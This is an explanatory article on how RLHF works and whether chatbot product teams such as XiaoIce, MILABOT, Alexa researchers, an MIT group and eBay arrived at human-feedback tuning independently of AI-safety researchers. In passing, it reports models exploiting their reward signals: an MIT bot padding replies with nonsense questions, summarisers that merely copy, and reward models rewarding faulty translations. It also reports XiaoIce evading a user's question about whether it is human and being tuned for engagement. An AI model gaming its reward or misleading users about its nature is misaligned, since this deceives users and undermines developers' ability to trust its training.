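# Human-feedback tuning by chatbot product teams outside the AI safety community

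## What is human-feedback tuning, and when does a team adopt it independently?

Human-feedback tuning means changing how an AI model behaves by using people's judgements of its outputs. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will judge favourably. RLHF became famous through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Much of the research behind RLHF came from people who worried that advanced AI systems might one day escape human control.

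Companies with no evident link to those researchers also asked people to rate chatbot replies, some of them years earlier. They wanted bots that would keep users company, answer their questions and not offend them. If these companies came close to RLHF, perhaps ordinary commerce would have produced the tools of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) anyway. Saying that they used human ratings is too vague to settle this, because that describes both a team that deletes rude replies and the makers of ChatGPT.

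### From pre-training to RLHF

A large language model begins with pre-training, which adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to predict the next token, a word or piece of one, in a very large body of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then drifts into other politicians, internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, replies with two sentences about Bush and stops.

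More text of the same kind does not fix this. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model that learns by imitating human writing is trained to imitate the bad writing too, and that its training objective does not distinguish a made-up fact from a slightly odd choice of synonym. Somebody has to supply information about which outputs are good.

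The simplest way to use that information improves the replies users see without changing the model. People label replies as acceptable or not, the team trains a discriminator (a classifier that scores replies) on the labels, and the system discards replies that score badly. Sample-and-rank goes a little further. The model, still unchanged, generates several candidate replies, and the system sends the one with the highest score.

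In supervised fine-tuning, the team gathers replies that people rated highly, or pays people to write good ones, and trains the model to imitate them with the same next-token objective as in pre-training. The weakness of this method is that it discards the badly rated replies. Lambert argues that RLHF adds something because it scores whole replies instead of single tokens and also pushes the model away from replies that people disliked.

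RLHF needs a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, swapping the last layer for one that outputs a score. Raters could in principle supply the numbers directly, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. So raters look at two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. For a prompt x, the training loss on one such pair is

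loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made, so the loss is small when the preferred reply already scores well above the other. Only the gap counts: adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

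A discriminator and a reward model both turn human judgements into a score for a reply. Teams train a discriminator on yes-or-no labels and a reward model on choices between replies, but the bigger difference is often how the team uses the score. A team that uses a reward model only to rank candidate replies is still doing sample-and-rank.

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the language model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats many times, and no person has to read the new replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes running this stage on 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT.

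The danger is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human opinion, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find strange outputs that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The full objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model (in InstructGPT, the model after supervised fine-tuning), and y is a reply generated by π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

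### A small example

Suppose a user writes that they have failed their driving test, and the model can give only two replies, one sympathetic and one curt. A rater prefers the sympathetic reply. The scores in this example are invented. The untrained reward model scores the sympathetic reply 0.5 and the curt one 1.0, so the gap is −0.5, σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. After training, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the gap is 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13.

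Reinforcement learning starts from the original model, which gives the sympathetic reply 20% of the time, for an average reward of −0.1. With β at 0.5, a model that always gave the sympathetic reply would earn an average reward of 1.5, but its KL divergence from the original would be 1.61, so it would score 1.5 − 0.80 = 0.70 on the full objective. A model that gave it 90% of the time would earn 1.3 at a divergence of 1.15, and would score 0.73. The best balance is at about 93%. With β at 2, the penalty for moving away from the original is so large that the best balance is only about 40%.

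Sample-and-rank does surprisingly well on the same problem without any training of the language model. If the system draws ten replies from the original model and sends the one with the highest score, the user gets a sympathetic reply 89% of the time. However, this takes ten replies' worth of computing for every reply sent, and it only works if at least one of the ten is good. If the original model were sympathetic one time in a hundred, ten draws would include a sympathetic reply less than 10% of the time. Still, a team could use a method very different from RLHF and give its users much the same experience.

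### The line from safety research to ChatGPT

A short series of papers led to ChatGPT. In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the game or simulator, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its prose. Training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries produced what they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some raters used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

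A year later, in September 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their raters much more closely and got better results on summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred their smaller RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) announced that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, was now the default on the company's paid service for developers. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT (2022) describes the same methods with changes to the data: trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both user and assistant, and ranked alternative replies.

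Even InstructGPT first reached customers through a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning. An earlier version went live in January 2021, and according to Ouyang and colleagues, the early versions were trained only on demonstrations.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the subject, lists supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Preference tuning often means direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the language model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Under a strict definition, DPO is human-feedback tuning but not RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies usually repeat the RLHF stages, updating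 the preference data and the reward models. The recipes have split up further in 2026. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes developers training many specialist models and merging them into one, and Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. The simpler recipe of 2022 is the right comparison for judging what chatbot teams did on their own.

### The market-demand claim

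The market-demand claim is that, without the safety researchers, commercial pressure alone would have produced the alignment techniques used on language models, at about the same time. The people who worked on RLHF disagree about whether others would have built it.

The wording is deliberately strict. It includes "at about the same time" because somebody would probably have tried RLHF eventually, so the claim would be hard to dispute without a time limit. "The techniques" means a learned reward model and training against it. Including any method that works as well, as the driving-test example might suggest, would make this a different claim that is easier to defend. The claim that companies would have wanted polite and useful chatbots without any safety researcher telling them so is much weaker and hardly needs defending.

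A company that adopts a published method shows that the method is worth money, but not that the company would have invented it independently. Most of the evidence from after 2022 comes from companies adopting published methods.

The distinction is also hard to apply to the safety-linked papers, because they built on earlier work too. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and they name scaling it up to modern deep learning as their main contribution. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in work that included a 2019 study of dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues trace their way of modelling rewards to research on learning to rank, which others had used to order search results based on explicit ratings or clicks. OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique"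 when it announced InstructGPT. No one in this history invented the whole method, and one of its ingredients had already proved useful in search ranking, a highly commercial field.

The safety-linked researchers can claim to have put the parts together on large pretrained language models and kept going until the result was a product. But Ziegler and colleagues cite a concurrent paper by Böhm and colleagues, who also learned a reward from human evaluations of about 2,500 summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning. That is some evidence that the idea of combining these methods was circulating by 2019, though it is not evidence about chatbot companies.

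Teams can also use RLHF for different purposes, because nothing in its objective refers to safety. The score r stands for whatever the team asked its raters to judge, and a companion app could fit it to how often users come back. Within a single project, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) accept that RLHF has improved language models but argue that it is "woefully insufficient" for safe or ethical AI, partly because developers have left crowdworkers to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

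### Four tests of independence

Four questions help to decide whether a chatbot team came to human-feedback tuning on its own.

InstructGPT is easy to classify because its paper calls it a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team. In other cases, the company's name is a poor guide to whether a team adopted the method independently. The 2017 paper had six authors, three of whom worked at DeepMind and gave google.com addresses, so a chatbot team at Google was connected to them through at most a few colleagues. People also take methods with them when they change jobs.

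A team that cites Christiano and colleagues, or one of the later papers, as the source of its method has adopted it. A missing citation is weaker evidence, because people do not cite everything they have read. Citations can also show influence in the other direction. Ouyang and colleagues write that earlier uses of human feedback in dialogue, translation and story generation influenced the work they built on.

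One test is the motive a team gives for its work. Christiano and colleagues tie theirs to concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. Stiennon and colleagues say they were motivated in part by longer-term worries about misalignment. A product team is more likely to mention user satisfaction or the length of conversations. This is the weakest of the four tests, since authors write for their audience and may leave a motive out of a paper.

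The date a team adopted human-feedback tuning affects how likely it is that the team came up with it independently. Before June 2017, nobody could have copied the modern version of the method. Between then and September 2019, a team could have read about its use on games and robots, but would have had to adapt it to language models itself. From September 2019, the method for language models was public, along with code. After ChatGPT, it is sensible to presume that everyone had heard of RLHF, so a team that claims to have found it independently needs good evidence.

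The tests can disagree, and some count more than others. A 2021 system with no safety researchers among its authors and a purely commercial motive is still an adoption if it takes its method from Stiennon and colleagues. A 2018 system with the same profile that didn't borrow its method in this way is the best possible evidence for the market-demand claim, but only for the method it used. For example, if the team re-ranked replies, the system is evidence only that the market produced re-ranking.

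### Who counts as the safety community

The word "safety" appears often in chatbot papers, where it usually means that the bot should not insult people, repeat slurs or give dangerous advice. Researchers on toxicity, bias and fairness study these harms and other ways existing systems affect people now, such as handling some people's language badly. For the market-demand claim, "the safety community" means the researchers and funders whose stated concern is that advanced AI may escape human control.

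Toxicity and fairness researchers are left out because the claim is about a world without the people who feared losing control of AI, and toxicity and fairness researchers would still have been working in that world. Their concerns also overlap with a company's own. An offensive chatbot brings bad publicity, so it is often impossible to tell whether a team filtered its replies out of conscience or to protect the brand.

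The AI safety community has no clear boundary. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT for toxicity and bias as well as for following instructions, and they cite a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues on chatbot safety that used filtering, blocked words and data from people who tried to provoke the bot. Someone could reasonably define the community to include everyone who studied the harms of AI. It would then be much harder to show that market demand alone led a team to adopt human-feedback tuning. A team that used such research to tune its chatbot against toxic replies would no longer count as an example, but a team that tuned for longer conversations would be unaffected. On this definition, most of the remaining evidence of independent adoption is about making chatbots engaging rather than harmless.

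## How did Microsoft's XiaoIce learn from human ratings?

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China on 29 May 2014. The name means "Little Ice", and English-language news reports often call the bot Xiaobing. According to Chen (2021), it began as a side project of Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. Within days of the launch, Gao (2014) reported in *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot* that Eric Jing, the head developer, said Microsoft also wanted to use the bot to enter mobile search through WeChat, a messaging app owned by the Chinese company Tencent.

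*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), written by XiaoIce's makers, is the fullest account of how the chatbot worked. It reports 660 million "active" users, meaning subscribed users, by July 2018, on more than 40 platforms in five countries. Most of its figures come from Microsoft's own logs and tests.

### Conversation length as the reward

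Zhou and colleagues treat a chat as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. At each turn, the bot starts in a state (a summary of the conversation so far), takes an action according to its policy, and receives a reward and a new state. XiaoIce's policy has two levels. The upper one picks a skill, such as small talk, comforting or ticket booking, and the lower one uses that skill to pick replies until the skill's part of the conversation ends. The reward is expected conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a conversation between the bot and a user. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, had already made CPS the measure of success for this kind of chatbot. They contrast such chatbots with assistants like Siri, whose designers want to finish the user's task and end the conversation as quickly as possible.

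The reply "I don't understand, what do you mean?" often gets one more message out of the user, and Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which bland replies like it lengthened the current conversation. They therefore average conversation-turns per session (CPS) over millions of users, typically for one to six months, because people tire of bland replies and stop coming back. The long period also avoids penalizing useful features. A skill that fetches the weather in one exchange shortens today's conversation, but Zhou and colleagues expect it to make users trust the bot and talk to it more later.

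The long average can still miss a loss of users. In a hypothetical example, suppose all users chat equally often, and a trick stretches sessions from 10 turns to 12 but drives away half the users. If the rest keep chatting as often and at the new length, CPS is still 12 after six months, even though total conversation has fallen by 40%. The XiaoIce team also tracked the number of active users, which would show the loss.

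Neither number shows when people talk to the bot more than is good for them. Zhou and colleagues present a text conversation of 7,151 turns, spread over 29 and a half hours, as a sign that XiaoIce was forming long-term relationships. In the same passage, they say they set a 30-minute timeout on each session to protect the user's health. Makers of later companion apps tuned for engagement faced the same conflict between engagement and users' health. Google's team for LaMDA, a later chatbot, treated interestingness as separate from engagement.

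### From 820 candidates to one reply

When a user sends a text message, XiaoIce first rewrites it to make sense on its own. "I don't like him" becomes "I don't like Ashin" if the conversation is about the singer Ashin. Classifiers then label the topic and the user's mood, intent and opinion. A set of rules uses these labels to determine what an empathetic answer should look like. The answer must also suit the persona Microsoft chose for WeChat in China, an affectionate 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour.

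Candidate replies come from three sources. A database of paired messages and replies supplies up to 400. Some of the pairs come from social networks and forums. XiaoIce's own past conversations had added more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018, and 70% of its replies came from those pairs. A neural network trained on the database generates up to 20 new replies. A search through sentences from public lectures and news articles supplies up to 400 more.

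A ranker then scores all the candidates using a boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs measure how well a reply fits the last message, the whole conversation, and the intended mood and persona. For replies from the paired database, the ranker also compares the user's message with the one that originally drew the reply. The team trained the ranker on 50,000 dialogues that people had labelled. XiaoIce picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold.

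Each reply is labeled 0, 1 or 2. A 0 means the reply is irrelevant or unempathetic and likely to end the conversation, a 1 means it is acceptable and likely to keep the conversation going, and a 2 means it is empathetic, in character and likely to drive the conversation forward. The training examples include the message "I have a pain in my stomach." Replying that exercise is good for your health gets a 0, asking whether the user has been drinking hot water gets a 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets a 2.

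A rater looking for the most helpful reply might well have preferred the question about hot water. But XiaoIce's labellers were partly predicting whether the user would keep talking, so their labels already reflected the company's goal.

### What the tests measured

In a pilot study, three human judges used the same scale to rate replies from three versions of the system. The version that only retrieved replies from the paired database averaged 0.87, and the version that used only the neural network averaged 0.40. A hybrid of the two averaged 1.09 and reduced the share of replies rated 0 to 23.1%, from 35.0% with retrieval alone. Zhou and colleagues report a test set of 4,000 dialogues in the text but 5,000 in the table, and their 2020 journal version still has both figures.

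The pilot compared sources of candidate replies. All three versions used the same ranker, and the paper reports no version without it, so the results don't show how much the human ratings improved the replies. Some indirect evidence suggests the ranker was useful. Even with the ranker choosing, two-thirds of the replies from the neural network alone were rated 0. Yet adding the network's candidates to the database's raised the average, which would hardly have happened unless the ranker could tell when one of the network's candidates was better.

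The team also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. Adding the neural network and the sentence search raised CPS by 0.5 in two weeks, though the team says it typically averages CPS over one to six months. A topic manager, which decides when to change the subject, separately raised CPS by 0.5 over a month. The team had trained it on 50,000 sessions with hand-labelled topics.

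Average CPS was 5 for the first XiaoIce in 2014, 19 for the version of August 2015 and 23 for the version of August 2016, and it stayed at 23 through July 2018. In the team's own user study, conversations between people averaged 9. Chatbots in Amazon's 2018 Alexa Prize contest reached 14.6. Microsoft added the neural network in August 2017, when CPS was already at 23, so it cannot explain XiaoIce's rise. Microsoft also added images, voice and dozens of skills while CPS was rising, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from better-chosen replies.

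The classifiers for mood, intent and opinion are part of the empathetic computing module, released in July 2018. In a test on the social network Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, but active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues call this an A/B test but give no figure for a group without the module, so something else may have caused part of the growth. They still rank the module as the most important feature of that year's version, so the team evidently cared about more than CPS, the reward in its equations.

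### How close XiaoIce came to RLHF

The ranker was nearly a reward model, although the labellers graded replies instead of choosing between pairs. But the team used its scores to pick which candidate reply the user saw (sample-and-rank), not to train the neural network, which kept learning by imitation.

The ratings may still have influenced the network indirectly. Replies the ranker chose went back into the paired database after filtering, and the network trained on that database. This would be a loose form of supervised fine-tuning on well-rated replies, but Zhou and colleagues do not describe it as a training method or measure its effect.

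XiaoIce's system for commenting on users' photos came closer to learning directly from users. Its training data held 28 million images, each with six comments rated on the same scale. Instead of human raters, software assigned the 1s and 2s based on how often users followed up on a comment in XiaoIce's logs, and used randomly chosen comments as the 0s. In an A/B test, image commenting doubled CPS in conversations that contained images.

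The team used the Markov decision process from reinforcement learning mostly as a way of thinking about the design. The upper level of the policy was a set of triggers, some learned and others simple keyword rules, and the team wrote the policies for most of the specialised skills by hand. Staff did the trial and error themselves, releasing a skill, watching how many people used it, and then keeping or retiring it. The team writes that reinforcement learning could have trained the parts together "if we could effectively model users' intrinsic rewards", but leaves this to future work. RLHF's reward model is meant to be more or less that, a model of what users find rewarding.

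### Filters, Tay and the removal from QQ

The 0-to-2 scale had no separate grade for offensive replies. The team dealt with those mainly by removing inappropriate content and personal information from the database before XiaoIce could retrieve it or the network could learn from it. If a user's message contained something improper, or if no candidate was good enough, XiaoIce sent a reply that a person had written in advance, such as "let us talk about something else". Zhou and colleagues admit that these measures cannot catch every offensive reply, since even "Yes" can offend in the wrong context.

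The paper's ethics discussion also covers privacy and the risk of addiction, and states that users should never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine. XiaoIce did not always meet this standard. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it answers, "you'll know it after chatting with me more".

Microsoft Research and Bing launched Tay, XiaoIce's English-language counterpart, on Wednesday 23 March 2016 and took it offline in less than a day. Within hours of its debut on Twitter, Tay was repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that by Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a Microsoft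 spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Tay was a research project, so lost sales were probably not the main worry. The pressure came from public embarrassment, as users provoked the bot openly and the press reported the results.

A few days after XiaoIce's 2014 launch, Tencent deleted almost all of the bot's WeChat accounts, the South China Morning Post reported at the time. Tencent's stated reasons were a threat to users' privacy and "lewd language", according to a later article in the same newspaper. Commercial rivalry may also have played a part, since Gao described Microsoft as challenging Tencent on its own turf.

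In November 2016, after reports that XiaoIce dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and President Xi Jinping, Microsoft confirmed to Lui that it filtered "a range of topics" (*Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, 2016). It did not say whether they included political ones.

The filters did not prevent XiaoIce from being removed again. *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (BBC Monitoring, 2017) reports that Tencent introduced XiaoIce and another bot, BabyQ, on its messaging service QQ in March 2017 and withdrew both that summer after users shared screenshots of their replies. XiaoIce had reportedly told a user that its dream was to go to America. BabyQ made the remark about a corrupt political system, which drew more attention. In *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*, Li and Jourdan (2017) report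 that Tencent confirmed the removals but would not give its reasons, and that China's internet regulator did not answer their questions. Liu writes in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that it was unclear whether Tencent had received a government order or had censored itself.

The pressure still most likely came from the state. The government was tightening its control of online speech before a Communist Party congress that autumn, and Tencent had good reason to act before anyone told it to. Li and Jourdan quote an internet analyst, Wang Qingrui, who thought that having to obey the censors would push chatbot technology "to a new level". But when Li and Jourdan tried the WeChat version of XiaoIce that week, it answered questions about Chinese politics by saying it was "too young to understand".

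### Applying the four tests

Four Microsoft employees in Beijing and Redmond wrote "The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot." The paper cites none of the OpenAI and DeepMind papers on learning from human preferences, although they revised it late enough to include a newspaper article from September 2019.

For the ranker, the XiaoIce paper cites a 2010 paper on ranking search results with boosted trees. Jianfeng Gao co-wrote both papers. Chris Burges of Microsoft, another co-author of the 2010 paper, describes a related family of rankers in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (2010). So the technique came out of search research at Microsoft, seven years before Christiano and colleagues published theirs.

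The motive was commercial. Jing had hopes for mobile search, and the Japanese version of XiaoIce sent users shopping coupons. Zhou and colleagues say these coupons turned more users into buyers than advertising campaigns did.

XiaoIce launched in 2014, but "The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" does not say when the team first trained a ranker on human labels. The ranker it describes uses the empathy module released in July 2018, a year after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. It is still very unlikely that the team borrowed from that paper, because the underlying technique is older.

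XiaoIce is therefore good evidence that a product team could arrive at sample-and-rank without the safety community. It also counts somewhat against the market-demand claim, because the team did not build anything like RLHF even though it had human ratings and a huge number of users, and Gao had co-written a 2016 paper on deep reinforcement learning for dialogue.

A defender of the claim could reply that the XiaoIce team's main obstacle was the lack of a good language model. XiaoIce's network produced few good replies for reinforcement learning to build on, and since most replies came from a database anyway, training the network harder would have changed little for users. Pretrained models such as GPT-2 removed that obstacle in 2019, and OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-2 the same year.

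## Who else trained dialogue systems with reinforcement learning from human ratings?

The XiaoIce team left reinforcement learning to future work, but other researchers had applied it to dialogue since the 1990s, mostly in systems with a narrow task such as booking flights. A program can often check whether such a system completed its task, but not whether a chat was good, so people were the obvious source of reward for researchers who wanted to train a bot to chat.

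Dialogue researchers were learning rewards from people before the safety community took up the method. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, May 2016) describes training a reward model on users' feedback at the same time as the dialogue policy it guided. It appeared thirteen months before Christiano and colleagues published their paper. All eight authors worked at the University of Cambridge.

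### An entry for the Alexa Prize

In 2016 Amazon set up the Alexa Prize, a contest for universities to build bots that chat with people through its Echo speakers. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, the entry from the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. Twenty-two programs proposed replies. Some filled in hand-written templates, some looked up facts, and some were neural networks that retrieved or wrote replies. A dialogue manager then picked one reply to speak.

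To train the dialogue manager, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read conversations and score four possible replies to each from 1 to 5. The team collected 199,678 scores. Workers tended to overrate bland replies that would fit almost any conversation, so the team lowered every 5 to a 4 for replies from the four programs that benefited most.

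A small neural network learned to predict these scores from 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the workers' scores. Workers had rated about 46% of the replies it chose as poor or very poor, though sometimes none of the candidates was better.

Up to this point, MILABOT worked much like XiaoIce's ranker. The team then used reinforcement learning to train it to choose replies, and tried several versions.

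One version used a policy gradient, a method that makes choices more likely if they lead to high rewards. Alexa users could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. The team divided that rating equally among the bot's turns, but gave a turn no reward if the user's next message was negative. The team ultimately cared about real users' ratings, but one rating per conversation is a poor guide to which replies led to it. The team also fitted a reward model to ratings from 4,340 conversations. Its mean squared error was 0.96, barely better than the 0.99 from always guessing the average.

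Another version used Q-learning, which estimates how much total reward will follow from each choice. The reward came from the network that predicted the Mechanical Turk scores. Q-learning also requires some idea of how users will react, so the team built a rough simulator. It predicted only the next message's type (a question or a greeting, for example), whether it would be positive or negative, and whether it would be generic. The simulator then drew a matching real conversation from the logs, and the dialogue manager chose its next reply.

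The Q-learning version trained a policy against a reward model fitted to human judgements, so by a literal definition it was RLHF. But the policy only chose among replies from 22 other programs, and what it learned from the ratings did not change how those programs generated replies. To avoid overfitting, the team let Q-learning adjust only the last part of the network that chose the replies.

The team tested the versions on Alexa users, assigning each conversation to one at random. The average ratings for the two main versions were:

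| Test in 2017 | Q-learning | Policy gradient | Ratings collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | 3.15 | 2.86 | over 1,000, across six versions |
| 6 to 15 August | 2.92 | 3.06 | about 800 |
| 15 to 21 August | 3.06 | 3.03 | about 600 |

In the July test, Q-learning beat all five alternatives by a statistically significant margin. The policy gradient only tied with a simple rule that used Amazon's question-answering service when it could and a template otherwise. The network trained on Mechanical Turk scores without reinforcement learning got 2.80, slightly below the simple rule. All teams in the semi-finals averaged 2.92, and the finalists averaged 3.31.

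Q-learning's lead then disappeared. Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience had changed, since many users in the July test seemed to be children on summer holiday, who may have been more forgiving of Q-learning's riskier replies. The July result may also have been partly luck, since the significance test was one-tailed and Q-learning was compared with five alternatives. The later tests did not include the simple rule, so they cannot show whether either version was still better than it.

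The policy gradient produced the longest conversations in July, at 37.5 messages counting both sides, compared with 30.3 for Q-learning. But its users were no happier, which is a reason to be wary of treating conversation length as the goal, as XiaoIce's makers did.

The evidence suggests that MILABOT was developed independently of the AI safety community. Christiano and colleagues published only weeks before MILABOT's live tests began, and the MILABOT paper does not cite them. It does cite 2016 work by Yu, Xu, Black and Rudnicky, whose chatbot already used reinforcement learning with a reward function learned from crowdworkers' annotations. Yoshua Bengio, one of MILABOT's authors, became well known for warning about advanced AI only years later.

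This work is weaker evidence about the market because it was done by academics who gave advancing AI research as their main motivation. Amazon provided money, computing power and, most importantly, users, but did not direct the method.

### Training the generator

Amazon's own staff went further with data from the same contest. *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (Yi, Goel and colleagues, 2019) had nine authors, of whom five worked at Alexa AI and the others listed affiliations at Google, Uber and two universities. Annotators read more than 15,000 contest conversations and answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it was comprehensible, on topic and interesting, and whether they would want to continue the conversation. The team trained classifiers to predict the answers, with mixed results. Annotators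 found only 16% of replies interesting, so always answering "no" to that question would have been right 84% of the time, while the classifier was right 83% of the time.

Yi and colleagues used the classifiers in two ways. They applied sample-and-rank to 15 candidate replies, and they trained the generator to raise the classifiers' scores. For this training, they fed the classifiers the generator's word probabilities instead of chosen words. Because probabilities change smoothly, they could use ordinary gradient descent without reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the replies from each method to the original model's, and the combination did best.

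This paper came out in April 2019, five months before OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-2. Apart from the algorithm, its method was close to RLHF, because it trained a whole generator to score well on a model of human judgements. The training objective also kept a term for imitating existing replies, which probably had some of the effect of a KL penalty. The related-work section discusses dialogue and translation research and does not mention Christiano and colleagues. This is the best evidence so far for the market-demand claim. However, the generator was a small recurrent network trained only on Alexa conversations, which limited how good any tuning could make it.

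### Where the KL penalty came from

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., July 2019) applied reinforcement learning to a whole generator. The researchers, all at MIT, put more than 40 dialogue models online, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies, and trained new models on this fixed dataset.

Users could vote replies up or down, but the team relied mainly on signs of enjoyment in what users typed: positive sentiment, long conversations, long messages and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". The team also rewarded the bot for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to what the user had said. They cite Christiano and colleagues as an example of people giving feedback by pressing a button, and argue that this method does not scale.

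Without a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, the bot learned to exploit its reward by asking a question in every turn and filling each reply to the 30-token limit with near-nonsense such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, it kept to plausible sentences but became more polite and cheerful. Mechanical Turk workers rated the bots on five seven-point scales, and the total was 11.9 for the plain Q-learning model and 14.7 for the best model with the penalty.

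The models' score was still low, at 14.7 out of 35. According to a footnote, the tuned models drew more of the rewarded reactions from users, such as laughing and typing more, than the original model did, but their quality ratings were no higher. Training on users' explicit votes worked no better, because too few people voted.

The penalty is older than this study. *Sequence Tutor*, an earlier paper by Jaques and other co-authors, took a model already trained to imitate sequences and tuned it to earn a reward while staying close to the original. It appeared in November 2016, seven months before the paper by Christiano and colleagues, and borrowed the idea from control theory, citing work from 2007. Ziegler and colleagues credit both Jaques papers for the KL constraint in their own method, and describe the rewards in the earlier one as based on music theory. Jaques and colleagues divide the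 reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty by β, but the two forms have the same optimum.

A central part of RLHF was therefore used in control theory, then in music, and then in chatbots before OpenAI used it on GPT-2. None of those steps depended on a product team or on concern about losing control of AI.

### Why eBay's star ratings did not help

The Montreal and Amazon teams paid for their labels, but a company with millions of customers might hope to get them for free. eBay tried this with translation. Two eBay employees and two researchers from Heidelberg University wrote *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018). Kreutzer, one of the Heidelberg researchers, did the work as an eBay intern.

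eBay's Spanish site let shoppers give one to five stars to machine translations of English product titles. The company collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the translations, their scores had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts did not agree well with one another either. Three other annotators, asked whether each of 2,000 shopper ratings was reasonable, agreed with only 42% of them.

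Shoppers may have been rating the product, the photograph or how their purchase had gone rather than the translation. Experts gave one translated title for bean seeds an average rating of 4.66, while shoppers gave it an average of 1.0. The rating box also had no explanation of what the stars meant.

Training on the star ratings did not improve BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The original model scored 28.4, while a model trained directly on the ratings and another trained on randomly shuffled ratings both scored 28.2. Adding a reward model fitted to the stars raised the predicted user rating but not BLEU, because the reward model gave high scores to translations with major faults. RLHF's KL penalty is meant to limit this failure, but it cannot add information missing from the ratings.

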